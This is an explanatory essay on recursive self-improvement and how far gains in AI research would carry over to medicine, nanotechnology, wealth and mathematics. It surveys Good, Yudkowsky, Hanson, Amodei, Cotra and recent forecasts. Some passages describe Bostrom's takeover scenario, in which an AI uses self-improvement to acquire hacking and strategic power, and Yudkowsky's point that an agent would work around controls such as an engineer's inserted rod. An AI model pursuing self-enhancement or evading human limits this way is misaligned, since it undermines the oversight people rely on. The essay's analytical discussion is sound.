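# How Hard Curing Disease, Nanotechnology, Wealth Creation and Mathematics Are for Self-Improving AI, Compared with Narrow Tasks

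## Self-improving AI, narrow tasks and open-ended goals

In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. Part of this already happens. Claude, the AI company Anthropic's own model, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Some people expect the process to end in an intelligence explosion, a very fast, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, soon followed by cures for diseases and great wealth. Others think AI could become extraordinarily good at improving AI and still leave most of the work of curing disease and creating wealth undone.

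### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's term

The idea goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Most of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is about how to build a thinking machine from artificial neural circuitry. Its best-known paragraph, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky reprints in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build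 it before 2000, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations, but his argument does not depend on that date.

Good's argument depends on a premise he left out. Better designers produce still better designers only if their ability grows at least as fast as the difficulty of the next improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes it among some thirty other formulations from six decades.

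Good's claim that better machines would lead to the last invention people need to make depends on his definition of the machine as superior to people at every intellectual activity. A real system might become very good at designing AI without meeting that definition. A system that did meet it would surpass people only at intellectual activities, which may or may not be most of what curing a disease or making a fortune requires.

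Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think the later phrase "recursive self-improvement" plausibly originated with Yudkowsky, and trace it to his writing of 2001. His blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (December 2008) gave the phrase a narrow sense. His example is an AI asked to find a better version of the algorithm it uses to store and retrieve memories. If it finds one, it can adopt it and approach the next problem with a better memory. The invention of farming fed more inventors, but it was not recursive in this sense because their brains stayed the same.

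Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. An owner who spends the interest each year has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, so the total follows a straight line, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, growth depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, and the solution is the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky used this equation to explain why he did not expect old trends to continue once a new feedback loop had appeared, but he did not believe that such an equation could describe a real self-improving AI.

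The self-improvement loop can also stall. A compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can optimise its own code. It then runs perhaps 50% faster, but a second pass brings no further improvement. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would either stall in this way or "FOOM", his word for explosive self-improvement, with very little in between. The economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in the debate, replied that economies are full of loops in which one kind of growth makes another easier, but few of them explode because people make the easiest improvements first. Hanson thought that the mere existence of a model in which growth explodes was weak evidence that it would happen.

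### Four claims under one name

People have since used the term much more broadly than Yudkowsky did. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, finds that some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI capability to AI development. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, in Anthropic's essay, reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that a laboratory staffed by AI researchers is still not what Yudkowsky meant, because none of those AIs has to rewrite the algorithm it runs on.

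The wording matters because people move from a modest claim to a dramatic one without noticing. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in technical use and define the separate claims instead.

The weakest claim about self-improving AI is that AI helps with AI research. Almost every technology has a similar feedback loop. For example, engineers use computers to design new computers.

A stronger claim is that AI could automate the research. Cunningham and colleagues define this as AI being able to make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption.

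Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Fast progress during that growth does not show that AI could keep accelerating without it.

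In formal models, an intelligence explosion means that capability reaches infinity in finite time. If capability doubles every 12 months, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, continuing as 12 divided by 5, 6 and so on, growth accelerates, but the total time still increases without limit, so capability is finite on every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the last, starting with 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. No physical system does this. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow such growth into an S-curve long before that point, though nobody knows where the slowdown would begin.

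None of these claims guarantees the next. Even if AI matched every human researcher, progress might still slow down because ideas become harder to find or there are not enough chips for experiments. How strong the feedback has to be depends on measurable quantities, all of which Good leaves out when he writes "unquestionably."

### One turn of the loop

A checkable task is one whose result a program can check automatically and with little computation, for instance with a test suite or a proof checker. At every release, Anthropic gives its models one such task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The 52-times figure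 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world gain in training speed. The comparison between models, and with the human, is more reliable because all of them worked on the same task.

In each turn of the loop, the model proposes a change, such as merging two operations so that the chip fetches the data once instead of twice. It runs the changed program to see whether the checks pass and the running time falls. If both happen, it keeps the new version and starts the next turn from there. No person has to be present, and a bad idea uses up only one run.

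The second turn tends to yield less because it starts from a better program. Some components have little room to improve. A routine that already uses half of what the chip can deliver can at most double in speed. The AI may be unable to improve other components. Suppose a program runs for 60 minutes, 50 of them in a part that the AI can improve and 10 in a part that it cannot. Making the first part ten times faster cuts the total to 15 minutes, a fourfold speedup. Making that part ten times faster again cuts the total to 10.5 minutes, which is only about 1.4 times faster than before. Later turns can make the first part faster still, but the total speedup will never exceed six times. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, an acceleration that stalls unless AI begins to improve the other part as well. AI may do so, since some algorithms have improved by factors of many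 thousands and may have as far to go again.

A model's improvements to a program become recursive when the faster program helps train the next model and that model proposes better changes. Each round takes time because the next model must be trained before it can propose anything. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore includes two separate factors that slow the loop in its model. Further improvement becomes less productive as capability advances, and there is a delay before an improvement increases research capability.

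Curing Alzheimer's disease, unlike making a program faster, is an open-ended goal, meaning one with no fixed task list and no quick test of success. Even the meaning of "cure" is unsettled, since a cure might prevent the disease, halt it, or restore what a patient has lost. The same four steps apply. First, someone proposes a cause and a treatment that would act on it, which an AI may do quickly and well. Second, chemists make the compound, biologists test it in cells and animals, and doctors then give it to consenting patients. Third, researchers judge the results, which takes a long time because patients decline over years. A trial must last until the treated group could fare visibly better than the untreated one, and some harms may appear even later. Finally, researchers keep either a treatment or a reason to abandon the proposal.

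The second turn slows for a different reason than in the speed test. The proposer may have improved enormously in the meantime, but the second trial takes about as long as the first. Its steps must happen one after another, and the time they take, called serial time, can't be shortened by more workers or more thought. A successful treatment also doesn't make the AI better at AI research, the way a faster training program does.

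Better thinking can reduce the number of rounds of thinking and trials needed to find a cure. As an invented example, suppose a cure needs ten rounds, each with six months of thinking and two years of trials, for a total of 25 years. An AI that thinks instantly but guesses no better than people would take 20 years. If it also guessed well enough to need only two rounds, it would take four. Much of the disagreement about disease is over whether greater intelligence would mainly speed up the thinking or mainly improve the guesses, and over how good a guess can be before it is tested.

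The need to judge results has already shaped the field. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them study "bounded self-refinement", in which a system improves against a fixed, external standard. They define self-improvement as open-ended when the system also changes the standard. Training a model on its own output works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they cannot. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly finds, across 22 domains, that whether a domain gets an improvement loop depends on whether a machine can check the results, rather than on how good models already are at the work. In five of the domains, models are competent but no such check exists. These findings suggest that skill alone is not enough to start an improvement loop, but they rest on the researchers' own sorting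 of papers and domains, and they describe only the loops that people have built, which may be fewer than the loops that could work.

### Four goals, and what remains of them

Mathematics, curing disease, molecular nanotechnology and creating wealth all include tasks whose results can be checked, and it is easy to mistake success at one of these tasks for equal progress towards the larger goal. Molecular nanotechnology here means proposed machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules in chosen positions.

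| Goal | A checkable task inside it | The open-ended goal | What it takes besides thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Prove a named conjecture in a form that a proof checker accepts | Advance mathematics, including the choice of questions and concepts | Computing power, and people who take up the results |
| Curing disease | Design a molecule that fits a given protein in a simulation | Cure Alzheimer's disease | Laboratories, patients, years of waiting |
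| Molecular nanotechnology | Find a structure that stays stable in a simulation | Build a working machine that assembles objects from atoms or molecules | Tools that can build and inspect at that scale |
| Creating wealth | Cut one firm's computing bill with no loss of service | Make a firm, or a whole economy, much richer | Factories, customers, capital, permission |

Each goal therefore has easy and hard parts, and mathematics may have the most easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that a "narrow" acceleration would cover the optimisation of AI algorithms, much of coding and many parts of mathematics, because these are easier to verify, and that other work would lag behind.

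Wealth creation is an unusually ambiguous goal. It can mean raising one company's revenue or the output of the whole economy, and a company may grow rich while the economy hardly changes. Wealth also contributes directly to AI self-improvement, because revenue buys chips and data, which raise AI capability. A cure contributes only indirectly, through the money it earns or the health of the people it saves.

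An AI could count as superintelligent without being able to achieve all of these goals. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI that outperforms whole organisations of experts, but they deny that such a system would certainly be able to cure ageing or rearrange matter at will with tiny robots.

An ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense would leave no intellectual work for people. If an actual AI system became very good at improving AI, the work remaining towards each goal would depend on how far that skill carried over to other subjects and how much of the work was intellectual to begin with.

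## The view that automated AI research soon opens every other goal

Some forecasters expect skill at AI research to carry over to nearly every other subject. They also expect better thinking to overcome many obstacles that do not look intellectual at first. Several of them fear the result and want AI companies to slow down.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the view concisely in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his takeover scenario, an AI first becomes exceptionally good at improving intelligence. It then uses that one ability to acquire the others it lacks, including strategy, hacking, technological research and making money.

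The argument needs four premises:

1. AI systems take over AI research, and each generation improves the next.
2. The improvement is general, so the new systems are as good at biology or business as they are at AI research.
3. Companies run millions of copies, which gives every goal a larger expert workforce than it has ever had.
4. Where thinking alone is not enough, these experts invent better experiments, simulations and instruments.

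The four goals depend on different parts of this list. Mathematics requires little besides thought, so once the gains extend to it, a huge AI workforce could do most of the remaining work. Curing disease and building molecular machines depend far more on better experiments and instruments. Making one firm rich depends mainly on the gains extending to many skills, since a business needs engineering, law, sales and judgment about people all at once. Making a whole economy rich also requires AI to multiply factories and machines.

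### Why an AI would improve itself first

An AI does not have to care about AI research to start with it. Yudkowsky reasons that a roughly rational agent invests where it expects the highest returns and tries to overcome any difficulty its preferences allow it to overcome. He contrasts this with a nuclear reactor, where uranium bricks do not try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod that an engineer has inserted. Bostrom likewise counts cognitive enhancement among the steps that would help an agent with almost any final goal.

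The reasoning comes down to a short sum. Suppose a goal takes an amount of thinking time T if the AI starts on it directly. If the AI first spends a time d on improving itself and then thinks s times as fast, the goal takes d + T/s. The detour pays when this is less than T, which means when

d < T(1 − 1/s).

As an invented example, suppose the detour lasts six months and makes the AI think ten times as fast. A cure that would have needed 40 years of thinking now needs six months plus four years, a saving of 35.5 years. A tax return that needs two hours of thinking could save at most 1.8 hours, so the AI should do it without the detour. The detour breaks even on a task that would have needed about 6.7 months of thinking. This break-even length depends less on the speedup than one might expect. It would be a year if the detour only doubled the AI's speed, and still six months if the detour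 made thinking instantaneous.

A large number of small tasks can justify improving an AI before using it on them. Ten thousand tax returns add up to more than two years of thinking, and an AI company that sells one model to millions of customers has a roughly similar workload. The company can therefore have a reason to improve its AI first, even if the AI has no goals of its own.

The calculation also shows when the AI would stop improving itself. After the first detour, four years of thinking remain. A second six-month detour with the same effect cuts the remaining time to less than eleven months, including the detour itself. About five months of thinking are then left, so a third six-month detour would take longer than finishing the work without it. An agent that improves itself only to reach another goal therefore has no reason to go on forever.

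Faster thinking cannot shorten trials and other waiting. If the cure also needs 20 years of trials, the first detour still saves 35.5 years, but the total falls only from 60 years to 24.5. The argument also shows only that an AI has a reason to take the detour, not that it can. Nobody knows d or s in advance, and an AI might hold back because people have told it to, or because it doubts that its improved successor would share its goal.

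### How soon research could become automatic

The evidence on how long such a detour might take changed in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then sharply shortened its forecasts.

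In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the stage at which a company would choose AI researchers working without people over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That AI would have to do biology, law and accounting as well as AI research, so the forecasters expect the gains to spread quickly to other fields but do not treat this as certain.

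They reached these dates in several ways. If the AI's "research taste", its judgment about which research to pursue, continues its recent rise in a straight line, the date is July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. An exponential fitted to researchers' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs in which AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, gives a median of February 2027, but the date moves later when they also require the model to match an estimate for May.

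The full model predicted none of this, which is the argument's weak point. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-times speedup by November at less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the failure but could not settle on an explanation. Keeping only the few runs that fit the new evidence may give the right answer, but the model may also be wrong about what comes after the speedup. The forecasters' biggest single source of evidence was METR's report on one company.

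The group has changed its dates substantially before. Its original April 2025 scenario, as summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had superintelligence arriving by early 2028. By the end of that year the group had moved that date to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), thinks the latest change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than such forecasts imply, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

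Naam's data weaken the case for a quick arrival more than the argument itself, which would still hold if the same systems came in 2032. The argument depends on whether automated research keeps accelerating. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past data that the feedback could be strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

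### Hanson's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Hanson doubted that becoming superb at improving AI would make an AI superb at everything else. He opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by imagining a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve those same tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

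The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) describes how Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and led a skilled team that worked on this. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools it built had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

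Hanson thought that useful tools need more than decisive ideas, which he did not think Engelbart lacked. They also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Later in the debate he defended Cyc, a project whose staff typed everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, and its premise that machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If ability consists mostly of such knowledge, an AI that has mastered AI research still lacks what chemists know about chemistry and what shopkeepers know about their customers, and it has to learn these things one field at a time.

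Yudkowsky answered, as he had about farming, that the team had improved its tools but not the brains using them. He put most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next improvement, and thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. In 2013 he argued that an AI could put its gains into a larger and faster equivalent of a brain.

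He also appealed to evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the previous step of comparable size, which suggests to him that large gains in ability do not require exponentially more effort. Once people had started doing science, they learned astrophysics and biochemistry with the same brain, without evolving a separate faculty for each. On this view, an AI with a better way of learning would pick up the thousands of small insights for itself.

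Yudkowsky later cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view. This 2017 Google DeepMind program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and surpassed the versions that had learned from human experts. Hanson replied that Go was a single narrow task. This is a good objection because Go has exact rules and a program can easily play millions of games, whereas the small insights of drug chemistry can't be learned through self-play. Today's language models partly support both views. One general method produced skill in many subjects, as Yudkowsky expected, but it did so by absorbing a vast amount of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense. Measurements of transfer between subjects are more direct evidence on the dispute than either man's historical examples.

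Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that, with machine intelligence, the world economy would double in size every month to every year. The two disagreed about where such growth would come from. Hanson expected the whole economy to contribute to AI progress, with no single AI doing more than a small fraction of the work. If he was right, every goal might still become achievable quickly, but the advances would come from many specialised efforts at once, and skill at AI research would not be enough to achieve the rest.

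### Millions of experts

If the gains are general, companies can apply them to other goals largely by copying the model. Training a human expert takes decades, while a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimates that only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI. He thinks companies could run thousands or millions of AI systems at that level. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best people at almost everything.

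In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of chips available for running AI models multiplies by about 2.5 each year, and that each chip does about ten times as much work a year later at the same level of ability. Together, these trends give 25 times as many AI workers every year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI contributed as much research as all human researchers combined, another year of these trends would have it contributing 25 times as much.

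From this they infer that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate, they imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The first atomic bomb test would come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and people would walk on the moon in 1929.

The calculation counts researchers rather than discoveries. A team 25 times as large rarely discovers 25 times as much, because some members repeat each other's work and others wait for equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow generously for this, expecting progress to speed up only about tenfold while research effort grows far more. They also expect fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, to speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development.

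### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the most detailed case that large numbers of expert AIs would find ways to get around slow experiments. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks what would still slow them down.

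He borrows the method from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring another pilot, or in economists' terms, the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei proposes to ask the same about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? Where the answer is "not much", some other input has become the bottleneck. He lists five:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age no faster because the experimenter is clever, and many experiments have to follow one another.
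- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are inherently complex or chaotic, and even enormous computing power predicts them only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- Physical laws set limits that no intelligence can remove, such as the speed of light.

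Amodei thinks these limits, apart from physical laws, are firmer in the short run than in the long run. Scientists could develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. They could also build a bigger particle accelerator or help improve the clinical trial system. AI would be heavily constrained at first and gradually find more ways around the constraints, though some would never disappear entirely.

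Amodei's main example is biology. He guesses that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing or genome sequencing. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, and he gives three reasons. The same few people make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. And many came from small projects that few people thought promising, which suggests that lack of money was not the obstacle.

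A tenfold increase would give 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. Amodei is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. An invented example shows how these views are consistent. Suppose a century of biology consists of 100 discoveries, each of which needs a year of experiments, and the longest chain in which each discovery depends on the one before has five discoveries. A large enough workforce could make all 100 in five years. It could also make 1,000 in five years by running more chains side by side, if the chains were no longer. But it could not make the original 100 in one year, because the longest chain would still take five.

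The case for expecting a tenfold gain is weaker than the case for expecting that the gain has a limit. Scientists who succeed repeatedly may be more skilful, but they also attract better equipment and students after their first success. CRISPR looks like an overdue discovery because it worked, but thousands of other curiosities in bacteria led nowhere, and in 1990 nobody could have told which was which without doing the experiments. Amodei acknowledges that he is guessing, and the guess matters a great deal because curing a disease like Alzheimer's might depend on one long chain of discoveries rather than many short ones. He also assumes that trials of very effective drugs would take only about a year.

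Amodei does not rely on an intelligence explosion. In a footnote he says AI will probably help to create more powerful AI, but the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because other inputs soon become the bottleneck. His case for biology therefore requires many general AI systems that can direct experiments, and it would hold even if self-improvement stalled soon after producing them. He is less confident about wealth, because economies are complex and full of human constraints, and he doubts that governments would or should hand over economic policy to an AI.

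### From computers to factories

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, extends the argument to the physical world. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she expected that in the early 2030s AI would become better than the best human experts at any task they can do remotely. Such systems could at first direct human workers to build robots. "Maybe within a year, maybe within a couple years", they would control enough machinery to gather raw materials, run the chip factories, do the repairs and so make more of themselves. She sees a good chance that the world will change as much by 2050 as it has since people lived by hunting and gathering. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote in November 2026, after METR's report, that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

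Cotra makes a similar claim about nanotechnology and wealth to the one Amodei makes about disease. Software improvements alone would leave AI dependent on chips, mines and power stations that people operate. If AI and robots did all of that work, people would no longer limit growth. Cotra supports this with economic history, where growth rose from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC to about 2% in the richest countries today. One explanation is that more people had more ideas, which produced more food, which supported more people. Machines that build machines could restart that loop and run it much faster. The usual reply, she reports, is that people expected the same of electricity, television and computers, and none of them raised growth above 2%.

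The claim rests on a guess about robots, and Cotra calls her own uncertainty about how hard they will be "pretty wide". In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, written with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra thinks it nearly imminent that AI could keep itself going and growing if every human died, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They disagree about the limits of today's humanoid robots, whether anyone would profit from removing the last human workers, and tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but seldom write down. Tacit knowledge is the most practical form of Hanson's objection. A chip factory depends on thousands of small insights, and an AI that has read everything ever published may still have to learn many of them on the factory floor.

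## The view that self-improvement may stay narrow

If an AI must learn many of its manufacturing skills on the factory floor, it won't gain them by doing AI research. The same may be true of skills in medicine, business and most other work. If so, AI could become superhuman at improving AI, and progress in that work could speed up year after year, with much less progress in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues have modeled this possibility mathematically. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, has given the fullest explanation of why it might happen.

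### When the loop speeds up

Cunningham and colleagues start from algorithmic efficiency, A, which measures how little computing power a company needs to train a model of a given ability. A method that reaches the same ability with half the computing power doubles A. The training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

The model links efficiency to further discoveries through elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. Three of them matter here:

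- a is the effect of efficiency on AI capability.
- b is the effect of capability on the rate of discovery, meaning how fast researchers and AI systems find further gains in efficiency.
- s is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of discovery, since past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder.

A 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by a%, which in turn raises the rate of discovery by a × b%. With the direct effect added, the rate of discovery rises by s + ab%. Progress accelerates, with no extra people or chips, when

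s + ab > 1.

The threshold is one because the growth rate of efficiency is the rate of discovery divided by the efficiency already achieved. When efficiency rises by 1%, the growth rate goes up if the rate of discovery rises by 1.1% and down if it rises by only 0.9%.

As an invented example, suppose s is 0.3, a is 0.5 and b is 1.2. The sum is 0.9, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7% longer than the one before, so the loop keeps slowing down. A moderate increase in b, to 1.6, raises the sum to 1.1. Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the one before, and the loop keeps speeding up.

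In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, s is well below one and there is no ab term. These industries have needed ever more researchers just to keep growing at a steady rate. AI adds the ab term, but a small value of either factor can keep the product small. For example, a very capable research assistant contributes little to the feedback loop if better algorithms hardly make the next assistant more capable.

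### Two kinds of capability

So far the model has treated capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues split it into narrow capability, which finds better algorithms, and broad capability, which produces economic output. Only narrow capability feeds back into self-improvement. The condition for accelerating efficiency has the same form as before, but a and b now measure narrow capability alone, and broad capability does not appear in the condition.

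Better algorithms may still improve broad capability. Let p be the percentage by which broad capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. Broad capability then grows p times as fast as efficiency, so it accelerates only if p holds steady, rises, or falls more slowly than the growth of efficiency picks up. This gives the condition

s + ab + q > 1,

where q is the percentage change in p when efficiency rises by 1%. Economists call q a superelasticity, the elasticity of an elasticity. If q is zero, narrow and broad capability accelerate together. If q is negative enough, only narrow capability does.

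Suppose s + ab is 1.2 and q is −0.5. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, it is growing 58% faster than at the start, but p has fallen to about a third of its original value, so broad capability is growing only half as fast as it was at the start. Customers would see progress slow down even as researchers inside the company found their work speeding up. If p started at one and kept falling this way, broad capability could never rise more than about 7.4-fold, even if efficiency rose without limit.

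Cunningham and colleagues find a negative q plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. Ordinary growth in training might make AI better than human researchers at finding better algorithms, while its other skills are held back by a lack of data that nobody has collected. There is little evidence on the size of q. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. From this, Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity for overall capability is close to zero. But a benchmark can contain only tasks that somebody knows how to score, so the index could keep rising steadily while p fell for everything else. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed has the same limitation, since it covers tasks that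 are easy to measure, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

If self-improvement stayed narrow, Cunningham and colleagues would expect breakthroughs in computational chemistry as well as mathematics. The parts of medicine and nanotechnology that chemists can do on a computer might therefore come after mathematics, and running a business would come much later.

They think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, but they call their clean split a strong simplification and concede that gains could spill over. An AI trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. In the model, p would then jump, and the narrow acceleration would soon become broad. The equations therefore show only that self-improvement could stay narrow.

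### Growth spurts

Narrow acceleration might itself turn out to be a growth spurt, as with the program that AI could speed up only in part. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, a training method consists of two processes whose computing costs add up, with efficiencies A1 and A2. The overall efficiency A is then given by

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2.

Suppose that AI can improve only the second process and that both efficiencies start at 1, so A starts at 0.5.

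| Efficiency of the second process (A2) | Overall efficiency (A) | Gain since the start | Effect on A of a further 1% gain in A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 times | 0.33% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82 times | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98 times | 0.01% |

Even a perfect second process that used no resources would only double A. Long before that point, further gains in A2 would hardly make the AI more capable, so the AI would stop getting better at finding them. For overall efficiency to keep accelerating, each 1% gain in A2 would eventually have to raise the rate of discovery in that process by more than 2%, with almost no help from better AI. In past industries the increase has not reached even 1%, so the spurt ends.

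AI will probably first improve processes where the results are easy to check, such as running a finished model at lower cost. A new architecture is harder to check, because a researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether it works.

METR measured how quickly the easy gains run out by having an AI agent speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human contributors also compete to train faster. The agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. The human contributors' returns fell much more slowly, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% speedup. The agent's result comes from a single run and shows the effect of spending more on the same AI. In a self-improvement loop, a better AI would take over and might find gains that its predecessor missed.

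Algorithmic gains may also depend on growing computing power. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms had improved much more for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 2 to 10 lifts capability from 20 to 100. Raising A further has no effect until the company gets more chips. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. An AI working with a fixed supply might look for and find different ones.

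### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also put numbers into their condition. They separate two steps within b: better AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces discoveries. The condition then becomes a product of three factors:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1.

They estimate the first factor from history. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The third factor comes from the Epoch index and is about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven index points. The second factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional index point must add about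 15% to research productivity. Seven points would then roughly triple research effort, enough to produce the next tripling of efficiency without new people or chips.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research effort, and the loop would fall short.

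Several of these inputs could be badly wrong. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research, which needs chips as well as labour. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on the gain from the latest point, which has probably been rising. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model in autumn 2026 told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain. If fewer than about four and a half index points separate the two models, the gain per point exceeded the 15% threshold, at least by the staff's informal reports.

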